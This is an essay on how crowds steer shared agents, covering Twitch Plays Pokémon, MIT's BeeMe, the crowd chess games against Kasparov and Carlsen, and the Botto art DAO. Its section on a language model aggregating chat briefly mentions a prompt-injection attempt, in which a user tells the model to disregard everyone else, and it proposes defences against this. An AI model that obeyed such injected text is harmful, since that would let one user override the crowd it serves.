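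Supporters of democracy therefore had more to do, since they had to vote on the moves and also defend the voting system, and they had less to enjoy. Aleta and Moreno suggest that some players preferred anarchy because the game responded constantly, even if not to their own commands. Sean Nelson, who wrote FEE's article, lost interest during voting because being outvoted made his suggestions feel irrelevant. Participation fell during the event under both modes. Kirwan's logs contain about 1.15 million commands and mode votes for 19 February, 0.55 million for 27 February and 0.7 million for 28 February.

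### Was voting slower but surer?

People who followed the event often described voting as slower but more dependable. PCGamesN's *Twitch Plays Pokémon seven highlights you may have missed* called it "largely troll and mistake-proof", and *Crowdsourcing Controller* credits it with getting players past the hardest challenges. Each action took less than a second under anarchy and at least five seconds under democracy.

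Voting should also be more reliable. Suppose a path runs beside a ledge for 20 steps and the game carries out only "right" and "down". Under anarchy, the character has a 36% chance of getting through without falling if 5% of the commands are "down", and about a 1% chance if 20% are. Under democracy, "down" would almost never win, so the character would nearly always get through. Voting also makes the delay less harmful by slowing the game. In 25 seconds, the character can take more than 25 actions under anarchy but only five single steps under democracy with a five-second voting window.

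The maze is the best evidence that this worked in practice. The crowd made no progress there for over 20 hours under anarchy and finished it after voting became available. The maze still took more than 40 hours in all, partly because supporters of democracy struggled to switch the mode. The crowd could also manage difficult tasks under anarchy. Kirwan's timeline shows that it had beaten four of the game's eight gym leaders, the main opponents, before voting existed. It later caught Zapdos, one of the strongest Pokémon, under anarchy.

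Nobody ran the same part of the game under both modes with similar crowds. Players chose democracy mainly for the hardest places, when they were already paying attention and trying to cooperate. Combined commands were introduced with voting and may have helped, although Aleta and Moreno think their effect was limited because few people used them. The record supports using voting where a single mistake can undo a lot of progress, as in the maze or the Safari Zone. It doesn't show that voting throughout would have helped the crowd finish the game sooner or more reliably.

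Voting also attracted an attempt at sabotage. On 23 February a streamer called Destiny asked his followers to vote for democracy so that they could release the crowd's best Pokémon, which would remove them permanently. He left after four hours without succeeding. Later that day, the crowd released twelve Pokémon while trying to fetch Zapdos from storage. PC Gamer blames the releases on a coordinated group of trolls, but Kirwan treats them as an accident, as do Aleta and Moreno.

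### Why a forgiving game proves little

The programmer chose Pokémon partly because a player can hardly fail for good. In Vooks' interview *Twitch Plays Pokemon*, he explained that losing a battle costs some money and sends the character back to the nearest Pokémon Centre. He also told Engadget, in *Twitch plays Pokemon but can Twitch beat Pokemon* (2014), that the game always waits for the player's input. Most gains, such as gym victories and Pokémon's experience, are permanent, so bad moves mainly waste time.

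Even a controller that presses buttons at random will finish a game like this with probability 1 if the game has a finite number of states, the end can be reached from every state, and the controller always has at least a small chance of sending each command. It may take far longer than anyone would wait, so the crowd's finishing time is better evidence of how well it steered than the fact that it finished.

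The crowd wanted to turn a Pokémon called Eevee into a water type so it could cross water, but ended up with a fire type. It then lost other Pokémon while trying to get rid of the fire type. The crowd still completed the game, but similar mistakes could cause a task with a fixed budget or a deadline to fail.

*Dark Souls*, which requires quick reactions, was much harder for a crowd. According to Attack of the Fanboy, a gaming site, the players of Twitch Plays Dark Souls made virtually no progress in 90 hours. The operator then began pausing the game for votes. According to Kotaku, a pause could last 50 seconds. The players finished after 43 days and 904 deaths. Because the operator introduced pauses and voting together, the result can't show how much each contributed. The crowd also depended on being able to try again after every death.

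After a defeat, Pokémon returns the player to a Pokémon Centre to continue the game, but an AI agent that can spend money or delete files has no equivalent way to recover. Nelson pointed out that the players also had nothing at stake. He suspected that charging for moves would make play more deliberate but drive most people away.

### Letting a small group choose its own rules

Lessel and colleagues tested whether better tools would help a crowd organise itself. Eight people in separate places controlled one character in *Pokémon Red* over a local network, which kept the delay small. The group could switch between several aggregation rules at any time, and the most requested rule took effect. Five rules were available throughout: mob, majority vote, and Legion's crowd-weighted vote, active and leader methods. The study had four 15-minute phases, which alternated between easier and harder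 parts of the game.

In the last two phases, the researchers added tools for organising. Players could upvote one another, and upvotes earned them points. They could use these points to propose a short-term goal for everyone to see or to improve the chance of having their own actions highlighted, or they could share the points with others. The researchers also added two more voting rules, an expertise-weighted vote that gave more weight to commands from upvoted players and a "proletarian" vote that gave those commands less weight.

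Every phase began with majority voting, but the group soon switched to another rule, after 63 seconds in the opening phase and after an average of about four seconds in the later ones. Expertise-weighted voting was the most popular rule. The group used it for 1,028 seconds, or 57% of the time it was available, and used mob for only 145 seconds of the whole hour. When the group had to light a dark tunnel, it briefly chose a single leader and succeeded within about four minutes. The original crowd never managed to light the same tunnel and found its way through in the dark.

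The added tools made the game more enjoyable. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for fun rose from 3.5 in both early phases to 6 and 5.5 in the later ones. Players also found the tools helpful for organising themselves, but did not feel they were getting further. Their median rating for progress was 1.5 in both phases with the tools, compared with 4.5 in the harder phase without them.

These ratings don't establish whether the tools helped, because the phases used different parts of the game and the phases with the tools always came last. The researchers had no comparison group and did not measure progress directly. The study also lacked the long delay and the saboteurs that hampered the original crowd. Even so, in one phase with the tools, the eight players steered the character back and forth for minutes. Lessel and colleagues attribute such hold-ups mostly to disagreement about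 how to proceed.

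## BeeMe: a crowd directing a person through an interpreter

A program could count the commands in Twitch Plays Pokémon because there were only seven. When people can ask for anything in their own words, someone has to decide which messages mean the same thing and which request the agent should carry out. Human operators did this in BeeMe, an online event that researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran on Halloween night in 2018. Two crowds each directed an actor around the MIT campus for about an hour, and the operators turned the crowds' messages into commands.

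The Tele-Actor, which began in 2001, was a forerunner of BeeMe. *Collaborative teleoperation using networked spatial dynamic voting* (Goldberg, Song and Levandowski, 2003) describes a version in which an online audience votes on a series of images and the results go to a "tele-actor", a person at the scene. *The Tele-Reporter* (Tang, 2002) recounts a trial at MIT where the audience was soon telling the actor to stand on a chair and bark like a dog. Votes could last five minutes and often ended in deadlock. Tang blamed the silliness on the lack of a goal and of any check on disruptive users.

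### From voting to chat

*BeeMe* (Pescetelli, Cebrian and Rahwan, 2020) describes a science-fiction mystery in which each crowd's goal was to defeat an enemy by guiding its actor through ten missions. An earlier manuscript by the same researchers, *Real-time Internet Control of Situated Human Agents*, gives the number as eleven. Some missions involved simple movements or finding the way around campus. Others required the actor to talk to people or work with the other actor, and the last was a moral dilemma.

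The website randomly assigned each user to one of the two actors, without telling them there were two crowds. Users saw live video from their actor's camera. They could suggest commands, vote other people's suggestions up or down, watch a running tally, and chat. An operator in a control room spoke to the actor through an earpiece and had clear instructions to pass on only commands the crowd had agreed on.

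The voting system soon fell out of use. Pescetelli and colleagues report that users made suggestions in the chat because it was faster. According to *A collaborative quest* (2018), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, some people could not log in or vote, so the team switched to the chat. These accounts could both be true, since a faulty voting page would also be slow. The operators now had to read the chat as it scrolled past and judge what the crowd wanted.

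The site recorded 1,935 logins, and 683 people wrote in the chat, so only about a third of those who logged in had any say. Pescetelli told The Tech that some email addresses were fake and that the team suspected an attack, so some accounts were probably not genuine. The chat had 6,102 messages, and the actors carried out 91 and 84 actions, or about one action for every 35 messages. A new action came roughly every 40 seconds.

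Both crowds completed all their missions. In the last one, each crowd could betray the other's character or cooperate, and both cooperated. Before the event, Pescetelli told New Atlas, for *MIT's BeeMe giant social experiment puts a human under internet control*, that he saw three equally likely outcomes. The crowd might complete its mission, it might adopt and achieve some other goal, such as tormenting the actor, or it might jump from one piece of nonsense to the next. The first happened, but The Tech's reporter, who followed one of the two actors, saw no cohesive strategy. The players struggled to decide on commands, and at various points they asked the actor to smash a coffee mug, sing, and lie down in a hallway.

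### Commands that nobody seemed to have given

The operators did not consistently follow their instructions. Pescetelli and colleagues compared the commands with the chat and found that only 36% of one actor's actions and 22% of the other's came from commands that were among the crowd's most frequent suggestions. Operators often relayed commands that only one person, or nobody, had suggested, which the researchers call singletons.

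When an actor began making tea, one user objected that "nobody said to make tea", and another called it "a super old command". Several concluded that the whole event was scripted. But these users were much more patient when the operator followed a suggestion that had actually appeared in the chat, even if only a few people had made it.

Some singletons may have been fair summaries. If ten people write "run", "get out" or "we should go" and the operator says "leave the building", the command is what the crowd wants, but comparing the words would miss the match. Users could understand a paraphrase, though, and they still complained, so paraphrasing can't explain every case.

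The researchers suggest other explanations. The operators may have been overloaded, wanted to move the story along or help an actor who was stuck, or rejected popular suggestions as inappropriate or dangerous. In the manuscript, the researchers add that operators may have ignored the chat until the actor was free for the next action. The record contains only the messages and the commands, which are not enough to distinguish a tired operator from one who was quietly making the decisions instead of the crowd.

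The effect on the crowd was similar in each case. Picking out single suggestions works like anarchy mode in Twitch Plays Pokémon, where almost any command had some chance of going through, except that the operator's attention and taste determine the choice instead of chance. Users gain influence more by getting the operator's attention than by persuading other users.

### Messages that arrived too late

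Much of the chat was about an action that had already been decided. Pescetelli and colleagues divided the chat into rounds, each running from one command to the next, and observed that messages in roughly the first 40% of a round often referred to the previous action. With a new action about every 40 seconds, that is about 16 seconds. Video delay and typing time must both have contributed.

Late messages can make a crowd appear to want something it already has. Suppose 30 messages arrive in a round, and the first 12 are late requests to make tea. The other 18 are split seven, six and five between three ideas for what to do next. A program that counts every message will choose tea again, although nobody wants more tea.

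The operators also caused a delay. When two suggestions were about equally popular, an operator sometimes relayed one and saved the other for the next round, ignoring what people had written since. This gave the runner-up a turn, but the first action had changed the situation by then, so the saved command may no longer have been a good idea.

The simplest remedy is to discard messages from the start of each round, but this also discards messages from people who think quickly. A better remedy would be to record which moment of the video each user was watching when they wrote, and count the message only towards a decision about that moment. An agent that waits for its votes, like The Board's, needs neither remedy.

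### Six ways of reading the chat

Pescetelli and colleagues tested whether six simple algorithms could do the operator's job. They reduced each message and command to a verb and a noun where possible, such as "make tea". Each algorithm then ranked the pairs that the crowd had used in a round, and its score was the share of rounds in which the top of its ranking matched the operator's command. The researchers developed the algorithms on one crowd's chat and tested them on the other's.

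The strictest algorithm, full match, requires the most frequent pair to be exactly the operator's command. Loose match requires any of the five most frequent pairs to be exactly the command. Bag of words scores the best-fitting of those five pairs by the share of the command's words it contains. Indicator match counts a full success if one of the five contains at least half of the command's words.

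The last two algorithms use the indicator test but rank the pairs differently, so that recent messages count for more. Moment match scores a pair by the square root of the sum of the times at which people mentioned it, measured within the round. A pair rises in the ranking if people mention it often or late. Decay match drops messages more than 50 seconds old and gives each pair *b* the score

*S_b* = Σ *α* / √(*dᵢ* + *β*)

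Here *dᵢ* is the age of the *i*th message that mentions the pair, *α* is 1,000 and *β* is 5,000. If ages are in milliseconds, which seems likely given the constants, a message ten seconds old counts 58% as much as a new one, and a message 50 seconds old counts 30% as much. Two people who wrote ten seconds ago therefore narrowly outweigh one who has just written.

The table gives the scores on the second crowd for five of the algorithms. Picking at random would score about 2%.

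| Algorithm | All rounds | Without singletons |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | 5.5% | 21% |
| Loose match | 8% | 31% |
| Bag of words | 22% | 61% |
| Moment match | 31% | 84% |
| Decay match | 30% | 84% |

The 84% is less impressive than it looks, because it required only that one of five candidates share at least half its words with the command. By that test, "turn right" matches "turn left". The researchers defend the rule by arguing that a verb or a noun usually has only one sensible meaning in a given situation, so "turn" is as good as "turn left". That is reasonable for making tea, but not for choosing a direction at a junction. According to the manuscript, the indicator test had already done far better than the three algorithms before it, so much of the improvement came from the looser test. An agent can carry out only one command, and the crowd's most popular pair exactly matched the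 operator's choice in only 21% of the remaining rounds.

Removing singletons also left at most two dozen commands. It raised the full-match score from 5.5% to 21%, which is possible only if about three quarters or more of the rounds dropped out. Most of what the second actor did therefore had at most one visible source in the chat.

A more basic problem is that the researchers scored the algorithms by their agreement with the operator. An algorithm that perfectly identified what the crowd wanted would have scored badly whenever the operator ignored the crowd, and removing singletons keeps only the rounds in which the operator had some support. Pescetelli and colleagues acknowledge this and call for independent measures, such as user satisfaction. They could have tested the algorithms directly by asking users after each round which command they had wanted. The existing scores show that simple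 counting can roughly predict an operator who is already following the crowd.

### What the operators added

The operators protected the actors and the event from some of the crowd. Users the researchers call saboteurs demanded something irrelevant, such as "say 'yeet'", and repeated it in capital letters to force it through. Others made one joke and stopped, or told the actor to undress. Rules set before the event banned commands that threatened the safety, privacy or dignity of anyone, including bystanders. A person listening to an earpiece in a public building depends on someone enforcing such rules.

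The researchers also built a version of their program that reads the chat live and can issue the top-scoring command whenever the actor is free. It would have been easier to manipulate because its formula adds up messages rather than people, so ten copies of "say 'yeet'" from one user count as much as single requests from ten users. Counting only each user's latest message would fix this unless one person has several accounts.

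The operators probably also made the actors' behaviour more coherent. They could see when an actor was stuck, remember the current mission, and pass over a popular suggestion that would have undone the last step. The list of missions also helped by breaking the story into short tasks, which left the crowd little opportunity to pursue rival plans. The completed missions are therefore weak evidence that a crowd can plan. Nobody ran the game with an operator who only counted votes, or with an operator and no crowd. The manuscript suggests that the hour the crowds took is likely an upper bound on the time such a game needs, since the operators' arbitrary commands may have slowed them down. But if operators were helping actors who got stuck, a crowd without that help might have taken longer.

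However, users could not tell whether their messages mattered. Legion could replace a leader who stopped agreeing with the crowd, but BeeMe's users had no way to remove an operator. They could complain, and could compare the chat with the video, which is how they noticed the unwanted tea.

### A language model in the operator's place

A language model could now do this job. It would recognise paraphrases that word-matching misses and could read thousands of messages without a break. But it would have the same discretion as the operator, and the crowd might find its biases harder to spot.

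One likely bias is towards whichever instruction comes first. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of short, contradictory instructions. Among replies that followed one of the two, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in the same message, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When the instructions came in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. At most 2.92% of replies to conflicting pairs mentioned the conflict or hedged. A model told to find the majority view among hundreds of messages may behave better than one given two one-line instructions. Still, software that pastes a crowd's chat into a single message could favour whoever wrote first, and the model would rarely mention it.

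Models that summarise opinions show a related weakness. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 written opinions about ten public questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views and changed with the order of the opinions. A smaller model trained on people's ratings scored the summaries, and its scores correlated with human judgments at only about 0.48, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single score. Under-representing a minority may not change which action wins a single vote, but it matters more if the summary becomes the shortlist for the next round, because a minority's idea that is left out never reaches a vote.

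Saboteurs would also adapt. Yang and colleagues warn that a model without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour assertive wording, which BeeMe's saboteurs were already trying when they wrote in capital letters. A user could also try prompt injection, such as telling the model to disregard everyone else.

BeeMe's difficulties suggest using the model only to label each message with the action it supports, rather than to combine opinions internally, token by token, as some researchers propose. Ordinary code would then count one vote per person, give less weight to old messages, and publish the total alongside the messages it counted. If the model or a human supervisor refused the winning command for safety reasons, the system would record the refusal too. Users could then see whether a strange command came from the crowd, an old message or a veto.

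The labels would still leave the model some discretion. Suppose eight people write "make tea", five write "leave the room" and five write "go outside". If the model treats the last two as the same request, leaving wins by ten votes to eight. Otherwise, tea wins.

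## Kasparov and Carlsen against the World: chess moves chosen by vote

Chess doesn't need an interpreter like BeeMe's, because every legal move has an exact name and a program can count the votes. Two crowds voting this way have played competitively against the best player in the world. In 1999 a "World Team" lost to Garry Kasparov, then world champion, after 62 moves. In 2025 another crowd drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world number one.

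Most of the 1999 figures below come from Microsoft (1999), which organised that game. Most of the 2025 figures come from *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, a report by TarjeiJS for Chess.com, which organised the 2025 game.

| | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | more than 58,000 voters | more than 143,000 sign-ups |
| Votes per move | about 5,000 to 10,000 | about 16,000 |
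| Time for each World move | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Voting rule | most votes wins | most votes wins |
| Official coaches | four | five |
| Length | 62 moves in four months | 32 moves in six weeks |
| Result | Kasparov won | draw |

Turnout was low in both games. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) puts the usual vote at about 5,000 per move, while Salon's *Microsoft chess* (1999) reports Microsoft's figure of 6,000 to 10,000. Together, these estimates range from 9% to 17% of everyone who voted at some point in the game. Carlsen's opponents cast 508,000 votes in all, so on an average move about 11% of those who had signed up by the end voted.

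### How the 1999 team kept to a plan

Every other day at 3 p.m. New York time, Microsoft posted Kasparov's move along with recommendations from four young coaches. People could then vote until 9 the next morning, 18 hours of the 24-hour turn, according to the timetable in Krush and Regan's *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (1999). Irina Krush, one of the coaches, was the 15-year-old US women's champion.

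Microsoft also provided a public bulletin board. Marko and Haworth estimate that 90% to 95% of voters saw only the coaches' moves. Among the rest, 10 to 20 people became regular analysts, and Krush was the only coach who worked closely with them. She kept a public "analysis tree", a branching record of possible moves, Kasparov's likely replies and the best responses. When someone found a flaw in a line of play, Krush could add it to the tree so that others didn't have to find it again. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, considers the tree critical to the team's coordination. Krush then recommended a move and explained it to the casual voters.

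Move 18 shows how a plan could last for several votes. Kasparov's queen was attacking two pawns. Alexander Khalifman, a Russian grandmaster, sent Krush a plan to push one of them forward and later use a bishop to block the centre. The other three coaches all preferred a different move, but Krush's recommendation won by 43% to 35%. Two moves later, with the pawn already advanced, agreement was easier, and all four coaches recommended the bishop move.

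Bad votes did little damage because they were scattered. Nielsen reports that on one move 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. A reader commenting on Nielsen's essay pointed out that a typical position has about 30 legal moves. If half the voters chose among them at random and the other half split evenly between two coaches' suggestions, each legal move would gain less than 2% of the total vote from the random voters, while each suggestion would get at least 25%. Bad votes were more dangerous when many people made the same tempting mistake, and Marko and Haworth note that a few losing moves finished a close second in the vote.

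### Two plans in the endgame

By move 50, each side had a king and a queen, with one pawn left for Kasparov and two for the World. Later computer analysis showed that the World could have drawn from this position. At move 47, the chess master Ken Regan had written *World Team Game Strategy From Move 51 On*, which explained the endgame to voters in 30 steps. But the coaches disagreed about what to do, and the voters ended up combining parts of two plans.

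Before move 51, the World's king stood on b1, next to the corner square a1. Krush and the forum's analysts wanted to move it to a1, but voters chose a pawn advance recommended by another coach, Elisabeth Pähtz. US Chess' *Kasparov vs. the World* gives the margin as 38% to 34%. On move 52, Krush wanted the king on c1, out of the pawn's way. Two other coaches wanted it on b2, from where it could advance and protect the pawns, and b2 narrowly won. After a check, the king moved to a1 on move 53, so it took two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one.

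On move 54, the voters followed Krush again and gave up a pawn to free their queen. The idea came from the analysis of her earlier plan. With the king on c1, the sacrifice would have led to a draw, but the voters had mixed steps from rival plans, and with the king on a1 it lost.

The mixture did not make defeat inevitable, however. On move 54, the other three coaches had each recommended one of two queen moves, either of which would have kept the draw, according to later computer analysis. The voters lost the game by trusting the coach who had usually been right. The mistake was hard to spot, since Marko and Haworth put the forced win at 83 moves, and Kasparov did not find it when he analysed the game straight afterwards.

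### Stuffing the ballot box

After the vote on move 51, a forum member using the name Jose Unodos claimed to have rigged it. Bean, a participant, explains the method in *Chess Dispute*, an account from October 1999. Voters at first needed Microsoft's own software, which ran on Windows. Microsoft then let people with other systems vote by entering a valid email address, so anyone with several addresses could vote several times.

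Microsoft replied that ballot stuffing was impossible. On move 53 another forum member, Martin Sims, tested this by voting about 250 times for a move that gave away the queen. The move received about 5% of the vote and finished in the top five.

Sims proved that one person could cast hundreds of votes, but nobody has shown that repeat voting decided move 51. If 5,000 people voted, the margin of four percentage points was 200 votes, so one person could have produced it. But a coach also supported the winning move, which may be enough to explain the result. Other votes were even closer. On move 26, Krush's recommendation won by 42.61% to 42.14%, or about 24 votes in 5,000.

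A person stuffing the ballot needs only enough extra votes to close the gap between the top two moves, which can be tiny when coaches disagree and their followers split almost evenly. Bean points out that nothing would have stopped Kasparov from voting for a second-best move himself.

Microsoft responded by shutting out non-Windows users again, but Bean said people could also cheat by opening several accounts from one computer. Readers discussing the article suggested allowing one vote per internet address. Others objected that people with dial-up connections could get a new address by reconnecting, and that everyone in an office might share one. One reader worked with 300 chemists who would have had a single vote between them. The Board's CAPTCHA would not have solved the problem either, since it is meant to stop bots rather than people like Sims.

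### The late recommendation and the protest

Krush's recommendation was on time at move 51 but late at move 58, according to *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* (Regan, 1999). Some early reports, including the one from US Chess, mistakenly blame the result of move 51 on a late recommendation from her.

Kasparov's 58th move reached Irina Krush late because of an email problem. She had school the next day and sent her advice that afternoon. Microsoft accepted that she had sent it at 12:20 p.m. Pacific time, but said it arrived after 4 p.m., when staff were generally not available to update the site. Throughout the vote, a notice on the page said her recommendation would appear shortly, but it was never posted. Two coaches recommended a queen move that the forum's analysts already knew would lose the game, and voters chose it by 49% to 44%.

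Krush's advice would probably have changed that vote, but not the result of the game. In November 1999, Peter Karrer found by computer analysis that Kasparov could also have won against her move. Regan had at first believed that it would have saved the draw.

The voters had no option to resign, so forum members campaigned to give away the queen on move 59. Bean reports that this move won with 66.27% of the vote. Microsoft cancelled every vote for it, citing ballot stuffing, and played another move. Marko and Haworth agree that some people voted more than once. Bean objects that many who chose the move voted only once and that Microsoft never explained how it detected the duplicates. Nobody has published a count of the honest votes, so it is unclear whether the protest would have won without the stuffing. Microsoft later added an option to resign, which 51% of voters chose at move 62.

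### The draw with Carlsen

The 2025 game used freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row so players can't rely on memorised openings. Chess.com had expected Carlsen to win by a wide margin, according to the Associated Press article *Chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen is forced into a draw*.

On move 5 against Carlsen, the World nearly chose a blunder that would have lost a piece. The blunder received 35% of the vote, 700 votes fewer than the move that was chosen, which would have had about 39% if turnout was average. Carlsen told Chess.com that after the opening the World did not give him "a single chance".

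Participants posted more than 30,000 comments during the game. Dane Mattson, one of the five coaches, said that the team felt demoralised after its 12th move, although Carlsen later decided the move was good. The discussion then became more organised. People listed the moves that would ruin their position, predicted Carlsen's likely replies and tried to unite around an answer to each, so they did not have to reconsider everything at each new vote. They also adopted the aim of "maximum resistance", making Carlsen prove that he could win.

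The game ended when the World checked Carlsen's king repeatedly until the same position had occurred three times, which allows a player to claim a draw. The voters chose the repeating moves in one round after another, although The Independent reported that people in the chat disagreed about whether to take the draw or play on and risk losing.

TarjeiJS mentions no rule on computer help. The 1999 team used chess programs openly, but those programs handled its final endgame badly. By 2025, free programs played far better than any human, so a few influential people using one could have guided the whole crowd. The vote on move 5 suggests that most voters were not using one, because a program would have flagged the blunder at once. The people whose advice the others followed could still have used one. The draw is weaker evidence of the crowd's own judgement than the 1999 game, even though the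 result was better.

### Which conditions mattered

A shared goal helped but was not enough. Legion's workers all wanted to copy the same table into a spreadsheet, and they failed every time they voted. The 1999 protest shows how quickly vote quality can fall when people give up on the goal.

Seeing the position was not enough either, since Legion's workers could see the spreadsheet. Nielsen notes that an earlier World team lost badly to another champion, Anatoly Karpov, and attributes the 1999 team's better showing mainly to better coordination. That loss was a single game against a different opponent, but it suggests that a crowd needs coordination as well as a vote and a view of the board.

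Voters had a full day per move, which avoided the delay problem of Twitch Plays Pokémon and gave them time to analyse. That time would have been much less useful without a way to share their analysis. At move 58, the forum's analysts had worked out which move would lose, but most voters never saw their work.

Advice that people could check seems to have made the most difference. A chess player can refute a bad suggestion by showing the reply that beats it, so forum arguments could end in agreement. In the final endgame, the lines were too long for anyone to check fully, and voters made mistakes. Most voters never checked the advice, but they benefited from the few dozen people who did. Nobody has run the same game with and without coaches, so the effects of time and advice are hard to separate.

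### Who was steering?

By Bean's count, Krush recommended 53 of the first 57 moves. That figure overstates her influence, because other coaches often agreed with her and the moves from 40 to 50 were nearly forced. But she also won votes when the other three coaches united against her. One voter, a fairly strong amateur who commented on Nielsen's essay, had mostly stopped reading the other coaches' suggestions by move 18.

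The voters never clearly improved on Krush's advice by overruling it. They rejected it on moves 3, 6, 51 and 52. Their first two choices were ordinary opening moves, and the last two made the draw harder to reach. On move 54, they followed her when she was wrong and the other coaches were right.

But much of that advice came from other people. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman first proposed the rook move on move 15, and Yaaqov Vaingorten, who posted on the forum as "Yasha", suggested move 26. Krush wrote that her name was in some respects a pseudonym for the bulletin boards. The public event brought these people together, and open discussion let a stranger's idea reach thousands of voters within a day.

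Krush acted much like a delegate, except that nobody formally gave her their vote. She had to win the voters' support again each round, and they could drop her at any time, which BeeMe's users could not do with their operator. The voters had real power over who advised them, but contributed much less to the choice of moves. Another reader of Nielsen's essay, also a chess player, would have bet on three ordinary grandmasters to beat Kasparov if they could analyse together for a day per move. If that is right, a small committee could have played at least as well as the 58,000 voters.

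## Botto: an AI artist trained by weekly votes

Botto is an AI system that makes and sells pictures. The German artist Mario Klingemann designed it, and a DAO has managed it since 2021. Each week, voters choose one picture for auction. Every vote, including those for pictures that lose, also becomes training data for the software that makes and selects the pictures, so earlier votes help determine what people can vote for next.

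### How a round works

Each round lasts one week, and the rules described here applied in the first half of 2026. According to the Botto project's account of its art engine, a program combines random words and phrases into prompts, the short texts that tell an image model what to draw. Several image models turn the prompts into as many as 70,000 pictures a week. A "taste model", trained on past votes to predict future ones, then picks 350 pictures to show voters, as few as one in 200. *Botto*, by Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, reports that in 2022 the system made 4,000 pictures a week and showed 350 of them, about one in 11.

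The new pictures join 700 from earlier rounds. As Botto's *Voting Points (VP)* explains, the voting page shows two pictures at a time and asks which is better. Each picture has a score of 100 until it has had ten views. After that, the score is the percentage of views in which someone picked it:

score = 100 × (unique votes / views)

The page shows a high-scoring picture 80% of the time and a low-scoring one 20% of the time, so early luck matters. A picture that people pick half the time on average has a 17% chance of being picked three times or fewer in its first ten views. Its score is then 30 or less, and it gets fewer chances to recover.

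Voters also decide how many points to give a picture, and they can give negative points. Their points come mainly from staking, which means locking up the project's tokens:

points = tokens staked × share of the round remaining

Staking 1,000 tokens before the round starts earns 1,000 points, and staking them halfway through earns 500. Anyone who logs in gets 100 points free. Unspent points expire at the end of the round. People could save them until June 2024, when Botto ended this partly to prevent "vote dumping", in which dormant accounts spend a large stock of points at once.

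The picture with the most points wins. Botto records it on a blockchain as a unique, tradable token and auctions it online. The 349 pictures with the fewest points leave the pool, which makes room for the next 350. A picture stays in the pool for three weeks on average. Every thirteenth week, the system chooses the winner itself, without a vote.

The pool of pictures may be too large for people to judge properly. *BIP-98*, one of the numbered proposals in Botto's DAO, argued that most voters see only a small fraction of the pool and proposed cutting it to 512 pictures. With about five hours of voting left in May 2026, 71.9% of the votes were in favour, just above the two-thirds a proposal needs (MannyBotto, 2026, *BIP-98*).

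### Votes as training data

Votes retrain two parts of the system. The prompt generator becomes more likely to reuse features of prompts that led to popular pictures, and the taste model adjusts its predictions. Neither uses the sale price or gives extra weight to the winning picture.

Botto also counts the same votes differently in training than in the weekly contest. In the contest, 2,000 points from one person beat one point each from 500 people, but in training the 500 people carry more weight. A rich voter can therefore decide a week's winner more easily than the future style of the pictures. Large holders also influence which pictures stay in the pool, because since December 2022 Botto has removed the pictures with the fewest points. Before that, it used the score, which depends on how many people chose a picture.

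In the simple model's notation, ballots choose an action from *A*(*s*) and also change *A*(*s*′), the set of actions available next time. Since the taste model learns from many rounds, one week with unusual voters should change it little. That protects Botto from the sudden reversals that Legion's robot could make when a few voters dropped out. It also makes an established style harder to abandon, because new voters have to outweigh years of old votes.

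### How early votes narrow later choices

The clearest feedback loop is in the rule for dividing the 350 new pictures among the image models. Each model's share depends on how many unique votes its pictures received in the last round. Suppose two models each supply half the pictures, and the first gets 60% of the votes. It then supplies 60% of the pictures in the next round. If tastes stay the same, each of its pictures still gets 1.5 times as many votes as each of the other model's, so its share of the votes rises to 69% in the second round and 77% in the third.

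After eight rounds, the second model supplies less than 4% of the new pictures. Botto drops a model whose share falls below 5% and does not recover in the voting, so a steady 60 to 40 preference removes the less popular model. Pictures left over from earlier rounds would slow this but not stop it. Dividing each model's votes by the number of pictures it had on display would remove the feedback loop and keep the first model's share at 60%.

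The taste model can narrow voters' choice less visibly. If it wrongly predicts that people will dislike a kind of picture, it shows them few examples, so their votes can do little to correct it. By January 2025, Botto had made more than four million pictures that no voter had seen.

The project has several ways of countering this. The system selects some prompts and pictures that differ from what it has shown before. A new image model starts with 15% of the pool, even if few people know it. This gives the model a trial but doesn't protect it for long. If its pictures average two-thirds as many votes as the others, its share falls just below 5% after three rounds.

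Botto's theme changes every 13 weeks. A language model proposes ten themes, the DAO chooses one, and the software adds the theme's words to the end of every prompt. The DAO can also choose to have no theme, for example to see what a new model does without one. Botto's review of 2025 lists a proposal for "autonomous theme selection" that the DAO passed that year, which suggests that voters are giving up some of this choice.

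Since January 2025 the software has also "remixed" old pictures by feeding a randomly chosen one into an image model with a random prompt. This can bring back ideas that the taste model did not select. The voting page doesn't identify the remixes, so voters can't favour or avoid a picture just because it is one.

Some evidence suggests that Botto's art became less varied during its first year. Estorick (2026), who edits a magazine about digital art, looked at the 52 pictures chosen for sale between October 2021 and October 2022. The range of colours narrowed and human figures became rarer, while animals and other nonhuman forms became more common. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would a change in fashion among buyers or the tastes of a few large holders.

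Klingemann and colleagues already described the novelty picks in 2022, so the picks probably didn't prevent the narrowing. Remixing and competition between image models came later, and Estorick's analysis can't show whether they helped. A better test would compare the 350 pictures shown each week with a random sample of the unseen ones. If the shown pictures became steadily less varied relative to the sample, the taste model would be the likely cause.

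### Who votes, and with how many points?

Klingemann and colleagues reported that more than 5,000 people were evaluating Botto's pictures in 2022. Far fewer people now appear to vote in a typical week. *BIP-100* (MannyBotto, 2026), the proposal for a new delegation system that the DAO approved in June 2026, set targets of 500 new participants and twice as many weekly voters after the first phase, then 1,000 new participants and three times as many weekly voters. Both targets fit a starting point of about 500 weekly voters if every newcomer votes every week, or fewer if some don't. The 2022 figure may include people who voted only once, so the two numbers don't establish a decline.

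Voting points are highly concentrated. According to Botto's *BIP-95*, a large enough holder can put all their points on one picture and decide the winner regardless of what others prefer. One person with 100,000 staked tokens has as many points as 1,000 people using only their free points. That many tokens would have cost about $17,000 at the price Fortune (2023) reported.

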